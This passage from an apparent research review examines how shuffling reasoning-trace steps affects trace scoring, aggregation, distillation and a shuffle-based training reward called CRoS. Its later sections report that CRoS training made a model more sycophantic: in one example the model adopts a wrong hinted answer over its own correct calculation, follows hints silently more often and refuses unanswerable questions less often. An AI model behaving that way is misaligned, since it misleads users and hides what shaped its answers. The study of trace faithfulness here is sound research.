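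The reordered grade-school problems can't show whether a model uses order when it is relevant, because Chen, Chi and colleagues excluded any problem whose answer depended on the order of its sentences, such as a story told as a series of events. Excluding them was the right choice for testing whether irrelevant order distracts a model. Testing whether a model uses relevant order requires the excluded problems, with worked solutions to shuffle and a forced answer at the end.

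## Choosing among traces and combining them

Most shuffling experiments give a reader one trace, but systems often sample several traces for the same question and turn them into one answer. *Majority voting* returns the answer that the most traces reach. *Best-of-N selection* ranks the N traces with a scorer and returns the top trace's answer. *Synthesis* uses an aggregator, a language model that reads all the traces and writes its own answer, which may differ from all of theirs.

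Voting uses only each trace's final answer, so shuffling the steps can't change its result. Voting helps when traces make different mistakes. With two possible answers and five traces that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time if the traces are independent, but 60% if they all fail on the same questions.

Voting also leaves many correct answers unused. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 12 traces for each of 1,619 questions, three from each of four open models. In one run, at least one trace was right for 93.6% of the questions, while voting chose the right answer for 68.9%. Some of the correct traces were probably lucky guesses, since many questions have only two or three possible answers, but a good scorer should still be able to find correct answers that voting misses.

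### Ranking traces by confidence

Kim and Kim ranked ten traces per question with three scores. All three come from the probabilities that a language model gives to tokens as it reads a trace. Let pₜ(v) be the probability of token v at position t, given the question and the trace up to that point. For a trace of T tokens y₁, …, y_T and a vocabulary of V tokens, the standard definitions are

log-likelihood = (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

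entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

self-certainty = −(1/(TV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v)).

Log-likelihood is high if the model assigned high probability to the tokens in the trace. Entropy is low and self-certainty is high if the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Kim and Kim calculate entropy over only the most probable tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43.

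That 0.43 is the same whichever of the four tokens comes next in the trace. Self-certainty and entropy therefore don't measure whether a step was likely. A wrong step affects them only by changing how spread out the model's predictions are for the text that follows.

To find out whether the scores depend on connections between steps, Kim and Kim blocked attention from each step to the steps before it. If R is the ordinary score and the trace has K steps, the masked score is

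R̂ = (1/K) × [R(s₁ | q) + … + R(s_K | q)],

so the model scores each step as if it came directly after the question. A harsher version hides the question too. The masked score works like the additive reader, so shuffling the steps can't change it. If it picks traces as well as the ordinary score does, then seeing the earlier steps isn't helping the ordinary score to select.

Masking raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 0.75 points. It lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 29.05% to 28.69%, and hiding the question as well lowered it to 27.37%. A Phi model lost 6.9 points on average and more than 10 on GPQA-Diamond and LogiQA. Phi's scores, at least, seem to have depended on information from earlier steps.

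### Conflicting figures for shuffled traces

Kim and Kim's text, main table and appendix disagree about what happened when they shuffled sentences within traces. Here are the averages over five tests, with intact traces first and shuffled traces second:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 48.66 → 48.40 | 29.05 → 29.01 | 31.88 → 32.96 |
| Main table | 51.77 → 50.06 | 32.02 → 30.13 | 32.35 → 34.58 |
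| Appendix, self-certainty | 83.44 → 83.13 | 47.07 → 44.77 | 45.19 → 43.85 |

The appendix is more believable than the main table or the text. In the main table, Qwen3-8B solves 36.39% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, which is far too low for this model and suggests a fault in extracting its answers. The appendix gives 96.51%. Its results also agree with two other sets of results in the study, while the text agrees with neither table.

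The choice of method matters most for GPQA-Diamond. In the main table, shuffling lowers Qwen's accuracy there from 52.02% to 44.44%, or 15 questions out of 198. This drop is probably not a real exception to the general stability, because the direction of the change in the appendix depends on the method. Accuracy rises from 61.11% to 62.12% with self-certainty and from 56.57% to 61.11% with log-likelihood, but falls from 57.58% to 55.05% with entropy.

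However, order does seem to make a small difference to selection with these scores, mainly for the two weaker models. In the appendix's 45 comparisons (three models, three scores, five tests), shuffling lowered accuracy in 31, raised it in 12 and left it unchanged in two. On GSM8K, the largest test, with 1,319 problems, accuracy fell in all nine comparisons. The biggest drop there, 4.6 points for Phi with log-likelihood, is more than three standard errors even if we treat the two accuracies as independent.

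Kim and Kim also propose a score meant to reward connections between steps:

R_causal = R − α × R̂, with α = 0.5.

R̂ is meant to measure how fluent each step is on its own, so subtracting it should leave the part of the score that depends on earlier steps. According to the paper's text, this contrastive score beats self-certainty by 39.11% to 38.72% and is more sensitive to shuffling. But in the table for the same comparison, it does worse on all five tests, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. Shuffling there lowers the result by 1.0 point with the contrastive score and by 1.3 points with self-certainty. The table gives no good reason to prefer the contrastive score, since it selects slightly worse and is slightly less sensitive to shuffling.

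### Why a stable ranking says little about logic

Shuffling traces could lower their scores without changing which one the scorer chooses. Suppose two intact traces have log-likelihoods of −0.30 and −0.35, and shuffling lowers them to −0.50 and −0.55. Both traces become less predictable, but the scorer still chooses the first. To detect this, an experimenter has to compare each trace's scores before and after shuffling, as well as the final choices.

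The scores also give little weight to the transitions between steps. In "9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56", most tokens are predictable from the rest of the line. The previous line mainly helps predict the first few tokens, which have little influence on an average over thousands. A scoring model could therefore detect every broken transition and still produce nearly the same average.

Selection accuracy can also stay stable because nearly all the traces are right, so almost any choice would do. This must be the case for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where it gets about 96–98%. Kim and Kim report that selection accuracy on this test also stays stable when the end of each trace is cut off, but that result has the same weakness. Their cutoffs range from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens, and they give the average trace length as 22,000 characters, which is perhaps 6,000 tokens. If they did mean characters, the higher cutoffs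 leave most traces whole.

At the other extreme, a scorer may do no better than random selection even before shuffling, so there is no advantage for shuffling to remove. Kim and Kim give 23.9% as the accuracy of random selection for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. In the main table, Phi's ordinary score gets only 21.72%, and shuffling raises accuracy to 27.78%. A fair measure would subtract the random-selection baseline from both accuracies, just as the retention formula for single readers subtracts accuracy without a trace.

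A more basic problem is that a ranking that stays the same after shuffling could come from a scorer that rebuilds the dependency graph and checks every inference, or from one that only measures fluency. As with single readers, telling them apart requires changing the content, such as replacing 56 with 48 in "So b + 7 divides 56". A scorer that checks logic should then rank the altered trace below the original because the later steps no longer follow. A lower score on the altered line alone could just mean that the model gives 48 a low probability.

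### Building an answer from several traces

A scorer can return only an answer that some trace reached, but an aggregator can produce a new one. In *Beyond Consensus*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) found that an aggregator reading complete traces recovered correct solutions even when all the agents that wrote them agreed. Its beneficial corrections outnumbered its harmful ones. They attribute the gain to the aggregator assembling correct intermediate steps from traces that a vote would discard. Their system rewords the question without changing its meaning to get usefully different traces, and it always synthesises the traces, even if they agree. It scored 91.1% on 90 AIME problems and 73.2% on GPQA-Diamond.

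The number-base problem shows how this could work. One trace finds that b + 7 is 28 or 56, but adds these without subtracting 7 from each and gets 84. Another makes the same mistake in its final sum and also gets 84, but only after checking that "b = 21 works" and "b = 49 works". A vote gives 84. An aggregator that takes 21 and 49 from the second trace gets 70, which neither trace states.

An aggregator can also correct a unanimous mistake by solving the problem itself, since it is a capable language model that has the question and usually has room to reason. To show that it is assembling steps from the traces, an experimenter would have to delete the useful ones, such as the two checks above, and see whether the corrections disappear. A second control would give the aggregator as much room to reason but no traces. The study's results show that whole traces contain more than their answers,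 but its abstract describes no experiment that permutes the steps within traces, so how the aggregator reads them remains an open question.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an agent that combines the records of long tasks. In one example, the agent constructs a correct solution from records that are all incorrect. One hand-picked example can't show how often this happens, and here too the agent may have solved the task independently.

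Giving an aggregator traces from different models doesn't always help. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, cites conflicting evidence. Mixed teams of models outperform single models, but teams made up of one model consistently win when an aggregator synthesises the responses. Maryanskyy argues that a diverse team helps only if the method for combining its outputs is good enough, and calculates the quality threshold below which diversity hurts.

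Parulekar and colleagues' results are also mixed. They compared voting with Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models answer and then read one another's responses over further rounds, and allowed both methods 12 generations per question:

| Accuracy (%) | Majority voting | Mixture-of-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| MedBullets (clinical cases) | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 66.7 | 72.1 |
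| MuSR object placements | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Average over all seven tests | 69.0 | 70.3 |

Reading the other traces raised scores by five or six points on three tests and lowered them by about five on a fourth. For the object-placement stories, Parulekar and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the same error from one another's traces. An aggregator can take bad steps from the traces as well as good ones.

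### Combining traces through a graph

Some systems work out the structure of the argument explicitly before combining anything. In Parulekar and colleagues' method, a language model converts each trace into a dependency graph. A second procedure merges steps that make the same claim in different traces, so that 12 separate graphs become one. Each merged step c then gets a weight:

W(c) = α(c) × max φ(h), where φ(h) is the average weight of the premises in set h.

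α(c) is the share of traces that contain step c, and h ranges over the sets of premises from which traces derived c. A fact with no premises gets the weight α(c). The system calculates weights from the premises upwards and returns the answer with the highest weight.

Suppose 12 traces split evenly between the answers 70 and 84. All six traces for 70 contain the line "b is 21 or 49", which they derive from a step with a weight of 0.8. Half of the 12 traces contain this line, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the answer 70 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The six traces for 84 reach that answer by different routes. The best-supported route uses a line that only two traces contain, also derived from a step with a weight of 0.8. That line has a weight of about 0.13, and the answer 84 gets about 0.07. The system chooses 70, whereas a vote would be tied.

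Once the graphs are extracted, the order of lines in the original traces doesn't affect the calculation. The calculation still isn't additive, because the weight of a step depends on its premises. Shuffling could change the result only by causing the model that extracts the graphs to produce a different graph. An experimenter could measure this by extracting a graph from the same trace before and after shuffling.

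The formula is less strict than a logical argument, though, because it averages the weights of premises that are supposed to support a step jointly. A step that rests on one premise found in all 12 traces and another found in only one has a strength of 0.54, even though the argument is no better than its weaker premise. Taking the lowest weight instead would give 0.08. By averaging, the formula still pools the premises as if they were separate clues, although the graph records which steps depend on which.

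The graph method is about as accurate as voting, at 69.4% against 69.0%. Over 4,857 attempts at questions, it corrected 110 of voting's mistakes but got 91 wrong that voting had right. The gain is clearer when votes were tied, which happened on 5.3% of questions. The graph method was right on 49.4% of these, compared with 40.9% for a random tie-break. It also did better on questions of law, science and medicine, where correct traces tend to state the same facts and rules.

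The method did worse where correct traces take different routes. Some questions in FOLIO, a logic test, have "uncertain" as the right answer, and there are many ways to argue for it. On those questions, the method replaced nine of voting's correct answers with wrong ones and corrected one wrong answer. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the extracted graphs. When a weaker model extracted them, accuracy fell to 68.3%, below voting's 68.9% on the same run.

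These comparisons don't show that the dependencies cause the gains. A simpler formula that counts how many traces share each step, ignoring which steps support which, might do as well. Running both formulas on the same merged steps would show whether it does. Parulekar and colleagues also point out that agreement doesn't verify a step, since an error that several models share gains weight just as a correct step does.

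### Comparing traces where they part

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared errors by examining the points where traces diverge. Its system, AgentAuditor, adds traces to a tree one at a time. It compares each new step with the steps that already follow the current point, merges it with the closest match if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new branch. At each fork, a language model is given the steps the branches share and the next few steps of each, and picks the better-supported branch.

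Unlike a dependency graph, this tree keeps the order in which steps appear. Suppose one trace of the number-base argument runs A, B, C, D, E, F and another runs A, D, B, C, E, F. Both orders are valid, and the argument is the same. But the tree puts B and D on separate branches after A, so the auditor has to choose between two branches that don't contradict each other. Shuffling the traces' lines would create more of these forks. The system would probably do badly on shuffled traces because of how it builds the tree, so its failure wouldn't show that the language model inside it follows arguments.

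Across four multi-agent frameworks and four tests, AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than voting on average. Voting by definition fails every question where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. On those questions, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer 65.35% of the time on GSM8K and 81.82% on AMC, a set of competition problems.

The comparison with voting doesn't isolate the benefit of the tree, because Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor to choose the branch with better evidence regardless of how many traces support it. If the surviving branches end in different answers, the auditor can also solve the original problem itself and pick the branch that matches its own answer.

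### The order of the traces

When an aggregator reads several traces as one text, its output can depend on the order of the steps within each trace and on the order of the traces in the prompt. Either can matter without the other. For example, an aggregator might treat each trace as an unordered collection of lines but still favor whichever trace comes first.

| Method | Can the order of steps matter? | Can the order of traces matter? |
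|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | No | No, apart from ties |
| Best-of-N with a confidence score | Yes | No, apart from ties |
| Aggregator reading one long text | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency graphs | If it changes the graphs | If it changes how steps merge |
| AgentAuditor's tree | Yes | Yes, since it adds traces one at a time |

The best evidence on whether the order of traces matters comes from a related task, choosing from a list of answer options. In *Consider, Then Choose*, shuffling the list often changed the fine-tuned models' choices. The effect on an aggregator could be much smaller, because complete traces contain far more information than options alone.

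Researchers who compare traces take precautions against position bias. When Parulekar and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of two explanations was better, they presented each pair in both orders and allowed for order in their analysis. Yang and colleagues balanced the presentation of branches in their training data so that the auditor wouldn't learn to prefer a position. We can't tell from either precaution how large the effect would have been without it.

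A model can also read several traces without any of them coming first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, do this by reusing the keys and values that a model stores for each token as it writes. Later tokens use these to attend to earlier ones. If the shared part of the input ends just before position n, the system gives token r of every trace the position n + r, counting r from zero, so tokens with the same r share a position across traces.

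The aggregator can be sensitive to the order of steps within each trace, but swapping two traces should leave its output unchanged, apart from rounding errors. Each trace's stored values come from a separate run, so no trace has attended to another, and attention adds up the stored values regardless of the order in which the traces are listed.

The system matched or beat ordinary text-based synthesis on seven of nine datasets and came close on the other two. An aggregator evidently doesn't need an order between traces to perform well. But the system also used extra training and adjusted the stored values, so we can't tell from its results how much trace order affects an ordinary aggregator.

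### Does an aggregator pool clues or follow arguments?

An experimenter could use three shuffles to test how an ordinary aggregator reads traces. The first changes the order of whole traces, the second shuffles the lines within each trace, and the third mixes the lines of all the traces together, which also removes any sign of which trace a line came from. The test should use questions for which every trace is wrong and no line states the right answer, but the lines together contain enough information to find it. The aggregator should have to answer immediately, and the experimenter should check that it can't do this correctly without the traces.

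Mixing lines from different traces can destroy information if the traces use the same symbol differently. For example, x might be the base in one trace and the base plus 7 in another. "x is 21 or 49" and "x is 28 or 56" would then each be correct in their own trace but contradict each other in the mixture. The experimenter has to give each trace its own symbols before mixing the lines.

If accuracy survives the mixing, the aggregator doesn't need the lines to form separate arguments on the page. That supports only the weak form of the bag-of-evidence view, because the aggregator might still be connecting the lines by their content. Testing the strong form requires changing two lines, separately and together. Let L(x, y) be the aggregator's log-odds for an answer when the mixture contains lines x and y, and let x′ and y′ be altered versions of them. Then calculate

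I = L(x, y) − L(x′, y) − L(x, y′) + L(x′, y′).

For an additive reader, I is always zero, because the effect of changing x is the same whichever version of y is present.

Tao's rules would work well for this test. An experimenter could put the rules for F in one trace and the rules for G in another, mix the lines, and ask the aggregator for G(F(3)). The aggregator would need the traces to answer, since the rules appear nowhere else. If it combines the rules, its log-odds for the original answer might be +3 with no values swapped, −3 with either pair swapped alone, and +3 with both swapped, which gives I = 12. If it only pools clues, I would be zero. If an aggregator's accuracy on real traces holds up when their lines are mixed, and I stays near zero for pairs of lines that an argument needs together, then the aggregator is pooling clues.

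## Learning from shuffled traces, and rewarding dependence on order

In distillation, a *student* model trains on traces written by a stronger *teacher* model until it is likely to produce similar text. The student must then write its own steps, so disordered traces can harm it much more than they harm a model that only reads them. Researchers have also rewarded a model for writing traces that work less well when shuffled.

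### Fine-tuning on disordered steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from another reasoning model that had reached the right answer to a mathematics problem. A third model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, turned to checking earlier work or otherwise broke off a line of thought. Li and colleagues then shuffled 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps. In other versions, they deleted the same shares or replaced them with steps from other problems. They did not change the orderly write-up of the solution at the end of each training example.

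| Average accuracy on four mathematics tests (%) | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | 100% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The model averaged 66.3% after training on intact traces. Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7% before training, but the four scores in their table average 54.2%. Relative to that 54.2% baseline, training on intact traces added about 12 percentage points, and training on fully shuffled traces added about 2. By the retention formula used for readers, full shuffling kept only 16% of the benefit. In contrast, when Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of finished traces, readers kept at least three quarters of the benefit, even on code.

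The averages give the 30 problems in AIME 2024 the same total weight as the 500 in MATH-500. The fall on AIME from 40.0% to 23.3% is a difference of only five problems, while the fall on MATH-500 from 89.2% to 81.8% is more than three standard errors.

After training on shuffled traces, more than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Responses also referred to earlier calculations that didn't exist. The model may have been imitating its training data quite accurately. Since the traces are cut into steps where the text changes direction, nearly every step except the first probably opens with such a word. Shuffling a 13-step trace would put one of those steps first 12 times out of 13, or 92% of the time.

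Li and colleagues conclude that a student needs the structure of a trace, and that the content of individual steps matters very little. A student trained on traces that ended in wrong answers still reached 63.1% accuracy, and one trained on traces with 70% of the digits replaced by random ones reached 62.0%. But randomising every digit reduced accuracy to 2.7%, far below the result of any shuffle.

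Comparing 70% of digits with 67% of steps is misleading. A random digit is right one time in ten, so with 70% replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still give the right digit the highest probability. But the link between two neighbouring steps survives only if both stay in place, so shuffling 67% of the steps leaves about 11% of the links. Students may learn despite noise in either content or order as long as the right pattern remains the most common one.

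### Predicting a step before its premises

Training on a trace usually means minimising

loss = −Σₖ log p(sₖ | q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁),

where q is the question and s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps in the order given. The student gets credit for predicting each step from the question and the steps already on the page.

When the number-base argument is shuffled into the order E, B, F, D, A, C, the first term in the loss requires the student to predict "So b + 7 is 28 or 56" from the question alone. In the original order, that line comes after "b + 7 divides 56" and "b + 7 is above 16", so the student only has to find the divisors of 56 above 16.

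A reader doesn't have this difficulty, because it receives E as text and doesn't have to produce it. The same trace can therefore be almost as good as the original for a model that reads it, but far worse for a model that learns to write traces from it.

An, Imani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training* that the student may also learn dependencies that don't exist. For example, if D follows F, the student may learn to derive the lower bound on b + 7 from the final answer.

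Small models trained to multiply two four-digit numbers learned fastest when they saw the steps in forward order, followed by the answer. When the steps were reversed but the answer still came last, models solved only a few test problems, late in training. When the answer came first and the reversed steps followed, they solved none.

Order also mattered when a model only had to read the steps. An and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B to predict just the final answer from the problem and all the steps, and it did better when the steps were in forward order. A small model still learning a task may therefore need the steps in order, even though a large trained model can do without this.

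Two earlier studies found similar results. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) put worked examples in a prompt instead of training on them. An early GPT-3 model solved 48.5% of grade-school problems with normal examples and 39.5% when the reasoning in the examples was invalid. It solved 23.1% when the numbers and phrases in the reasoning were out of order, and 15.4% when the examples contained no reasoning. The model imitated the orderly reasoning in the examples even when the logic was wrong.

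Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small students on short explanations with their tokens shuffled. When the explanation came before the answer, shuffling cut GPT-2's accuracy on a common-sense test from 67.20% to 34.56%, well below the 63.11% it reached without explanations. Shuffling barely changed accuracy when the explanation came after the answer, lowering it from 70.92% to 69.56%. A student trained this way answers before it writes any explanation, so a garbled explanation can't disrupt the answer.

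### Readable traces that teach less

A developer might want users to read a model's traces without letting competitors train on them. This was the purpose of the conclusion-first traces that Ding and colleagues produced, which most people in their small survey found about as informative as the originals. As students, models learned less from them:

| Average accuracy on mathematics, code and science (%) | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
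|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.40 | 25.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.93 | 42.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.80 | 49.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.76 | 63.65 |

On AIME 2024, the 32B student's accuracy fell from 54.17% to 46.88%. More data didn't make up for the change, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on rewritten traces from a set of about 114,000 (43.60%) than on original traces from a set of about 17,000.

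The rewriting also removed self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait", so these losses aren't due to order alone. Ding and colleagues argue that these words influence training disproportionately because they are hard for the student to predict. When Li and colleagues removed all sentences containing such words from their traces, average accuracy fell by 3.3 points. That is about half of the 32B student's loss here, though the two studies used different traces and tests. Training one student on traces with only the self-talk removed, and another on traces with only the conclusions moved, would separate the effects.

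Putting a general idea first could help a student. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might first rewrite it as (x + 2)² + 1 and only then mention that squares are never negative. An and colleagues argue that the rewriting is easier to predict if the fact about squares comes first, since it explains why to complete the square. They found this kind of delay in nine proofs in a graduate textbook, but didn't train models on reordered versions of those proofs.

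The suggestion is compatible with Ding and colleagues' results. A student can often predict from the question that squares will be useful, but it can't easily predict that b + 7 is 28 or 56. Training depends on whether the text so far makes the next step easier to predict, and the usual deductive order isn't always best for that.

### Reordering without breaking the argument

If broken dependencies cause the harm, a student model should be able to learn from several valid orders of the same argument. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of logic problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a solution to each training problem and listed which earlier steps each step used. The researchers used these lists to build dependency graphs and generate valid reorderings. They added about 600 reordered solutions to each set of about 1,000 originals.

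They also tried random reorderings, which could put a step before its premises. Averaging the three test results for each model gives:

| Average accuracy on three logic tests (%) | Original solutions | With valid reorderings | With random reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.53 | 68.58 | 68.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.57 | 66.25 | 63.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.14 | 68.12 | 66.38 |

Valid reorderings raised all three averages by two or three points, although Llama 2 lost 1.1 points on one of the tests. Some of the gain may come from the larger training set. A fair control would add 600 more copies of the original solutions.

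The comparison with random reorderings is more informative. Valid orders did better in 15 of 18 comparisons, including tests where the premises were also out of order. But adding random reorderings to the original solutions still beat using the originals alone for two of the three models. The orderly originals probably limited the harm from the random ones, whereas the student models in Li and colleagues' full-shuffle condition were trained only on shuffled thoughts.

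Many random orders were also valid. He and colleagues calculated the share of possible orders that respect each solution's dependency graph. For the number-base argument, the share is only about 0.6%. In RuleTaker, one of the three datasets, it was above 90% for 44% of solutions. In FOLIO, where random orders did the most harm, it was at most 10% for half of the solutions. With FOLIO's premises shuffled as well, Llama 3 scored 76.85% after training on valid orders and 69.21% after training on random ones.

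Varying the order of the *question* can also help. When He and colleagues trained models only on the correct labels, adding copies of the problems with shuffled premises raised average accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Shuffled premises still did better when the amount of training was equal. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) found a similar benefit in self-distillation, where a model learns from a version of itself that can see a reference solution. Shuffling the words of the problem during training improved accuracy on intact problems, but keeping the reference solution in order was still useful.

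Even deleting steps needn't harm a student model if long stretches of the trace stay intact. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B model on only the beginning and end of each trace. It averaged 75.19%, compared with 73.51% when trained on full traces and 70.92% when trained on the same number of steps chosen at random. They argue that the middle of a trace is often redundant. Removing the middle may also do less harm because it interrupts the argument only once, while random selection interrupts it many times.

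Training on incomplete traces can still be worse than training on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learning to use websites completed 41.5% of its tasks when trained on full reasoning and 33.6% when trained without reasoning. It completed 31.0% when each piece of reasoning in its training data was cut off after 500 characters, and 26.8% when the cutoff was 250. The paper suggests that the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

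These results suggest that a student can learn from traces with steps in different orders or with parts missing, but has more trouble when many steps appear without the text that makes them predictable.

### Rewarding traces that shuffling disrupts

A common way to train reasoning models is to let them attempt problems and reward correct answers. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from a sound derivation, came from a lucky guess, or was settled before the model wrote the derivation. *CRoS* adds a bonus for correct responses whose answers become less likely when the steps are shuffled. The bonus uses the score F(r), the drop in the answer's average log-probability after the shuffle.

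The model, Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, trained on two kinds of puzzle. One asks about siblings, friends and colleagues, and the other asks for the missing numbers in a grid. The model wrote eight responses to each question. If c of them were correct and a response had the k-th lowest score among those, its bonus was

0.3 × [2(k − 1)/(c − 1) − 1].

With five correct responses, the bonuses are −0.30, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.30. A correct answer earns 1 point before the bonus, so these responses get between 0.7 and 1.3, plus 0.2 for using the right format. Incorrect responses get no bonus, and neither does a correct response with no others to compare it with.

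Ranking matters because the raw scores depend on how confident the scoring model is on each question. When *CRoS* used raw scores with a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, accuracy on unseen puzzles averaged 34.5% over five difficulty levels, below the 38.0% from rewarding correctness alone. Ranked scores gave 39.8% with a weight of 1 and 41.3% with a weight of 0.3. A weight of 1 is risky even with ranking, because the lowest-ranked correct response then gets no more reward than a wrong one.

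The ranking also lets the model learn from questions on which all eight responses are correct. The training method compares responses with one another, so a reward for correctness alone would provide no training signal on those questions. Not every ranking helps, though. A rival score, based on cutting traces short instead of shuffling them, averaged 34.1% with the same ranking and weight.

### What the reward improved

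*CRoS* tested the trained models on five kinds of logic puzzle and number game that they hadn't seen in training:

| Accuracy on unseen puzzles (%) | Untrained | Correctness reward | CRoS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems of each kind | 37.0 | 41.8 | 46.8 |
| 500 problems of each kind | 35.9 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| 500 of each kind, averaged over five difficulty levels | 30.8 | 38.5 | 40.2 |

The five-point gain in the first row is the headline result, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and it shrinks to 1.3 points with five times as many problems. The 1.7-point gain over all difficulty levels is about 2.7 standard errors from zero if the answers are independent, so it is harder to explain by chance in the choice of problems. That calculation leaves out chance differences between training runs.

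The gap between the two rewards also varied in other settings. A 12-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6% with the CRoS reward and 50.6% with the correctness reward. When the 4B model trained on five number games instead of the original two puzzles, its accuracy at the default difficulty was almost the same with either reward (41.0% and 40.8%).

It's less clear that the reasoning itself improved. A separate model judged whether the derivations were sound. After CRoS training, 19.4% of single responses had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, compared with 18.8% after correctness training. But CRoS training also produced more correct answers, and the share of correct answers with reasoning judged sound was about 42% for both trained models and the untrained one.

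The larger change was in how models responded to misleading hints. *CRoS* took questions that a model answered correctly, added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected the cases where the model switched to that answer. It then measured how often the trace acknowledged the hint:

| | Untrained | Correctness reward | CRoS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints acknowledged, according to a judge model (%) | 20.2 | 18.8 | 34.0 |
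| Hints acknowledged, strict keyword test (%) | 12.1 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.218 |
| Refusal on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.687 | 0.649 |
| Refusal on the Impossible Test (higher is better) | 0.113 | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Refusal on SelfAware (higher is better) | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.471 |

Acknowledgement improved for all four types of hint. It also improved under the strict test, which counted a trace only if it named the source of the hint. These results don't show whether acknowledging a hint makes a trace faithful.

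### Following hints and answering the unanswerable

Sycophancy, which here means giving in to a suggested answer, was more than 50% higher after CRoS training than after correctness training. The model also declined fewer of the questions it should have refused, such as ones with no known solution. Correctness training had already worsened all four measures, and the CRoS reward worsened them further.

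A model can acknowledge a hint and still be sycophantic. In one example, the CRoS-trained model was asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and calculated the right value, 0.234375. It then mentioned that metadata in the question gave 0.24609375 and chose that as its answer, so the correct calculation in its trace didn't determine the answer.

More acknowledgement can also coincide with more hidden influence. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which a model adopts the hinted answer, multiplying it by the share of followed hints that go unacknowledged gives the share of questions on which the model follows a hint silently. This is about 8% for the untrained model, 11% after correctness training and 14% after CRoS training. These figures are rough because they combine averages over different types of hint, but they suggest that the CRoS-trained model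 follows hints silently more often than the others, even though it acknowledges a larger share of those it follows.

*CRoS* attributes both problems to greater reliance on the trace. If a hint or an unwarranted answer gets into the trace, a model that relies more on the trace is more likely to repeat it in its final answer. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the reward increased reliance.

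### Reliance on the steps, or sensitivity to disorder?

A frozen copy of the original model processes the intact and shuffled traces and calculates the reward. The reward therefore measures how much the frozen copy relies on the order of the steps, not how much the model in training does. The model learns to write traces whose order matters to the frozen copy, but it may or may not come to depend on that order too.

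A model can also depend on a trace without depending on its order. GPT-OSS-120B needed its traces to solve AIME problems but did about as well when their lines were shuffled. A reward based on shuffling would therefore probably give many of those traces low scores. It could also discourage good habits, such as writing self-contained lines and repeating important results.

Conversely, a trace can get a high score for reasons unrelated to its logic. Its lines might contain many words like "those" and "above", or it might list several possible answers and end with the right one.

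*CRoS* tested whether the score depends on where information appears by inserting a sentence that reveals the answer at different points in traces and recalculating the score. The CRoS score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12, while a rival score based on inserting errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. But the two scores use different scales, and the CRoS score varied slightly more in relative terms. The shuffle also moves the inserted sentence, so its starting position can have little effect on the score. A stable score in this test therefore doesn't show that the score measures reliance.

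The trained model didn't obviously game the CRoS reward by writing broken or empty reasoning. Its traces averaged 1,762 tokens, close to the 1,890 after correctness training, and 74% explicitly derived the answer. Rewards based on cutting traces short reduced the average to 350 tokens or fewer, and at most 30% of those traces derived the answer. However, clear writing doesn't establish that the model uses what it writes.

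Part of the benefit may not depend on shuffling, because a trace can rank highly just by making its answer very likely when the steps are in order. Training another model with a bonus based only on the intact trace would show how much the shuffled versions contribute.

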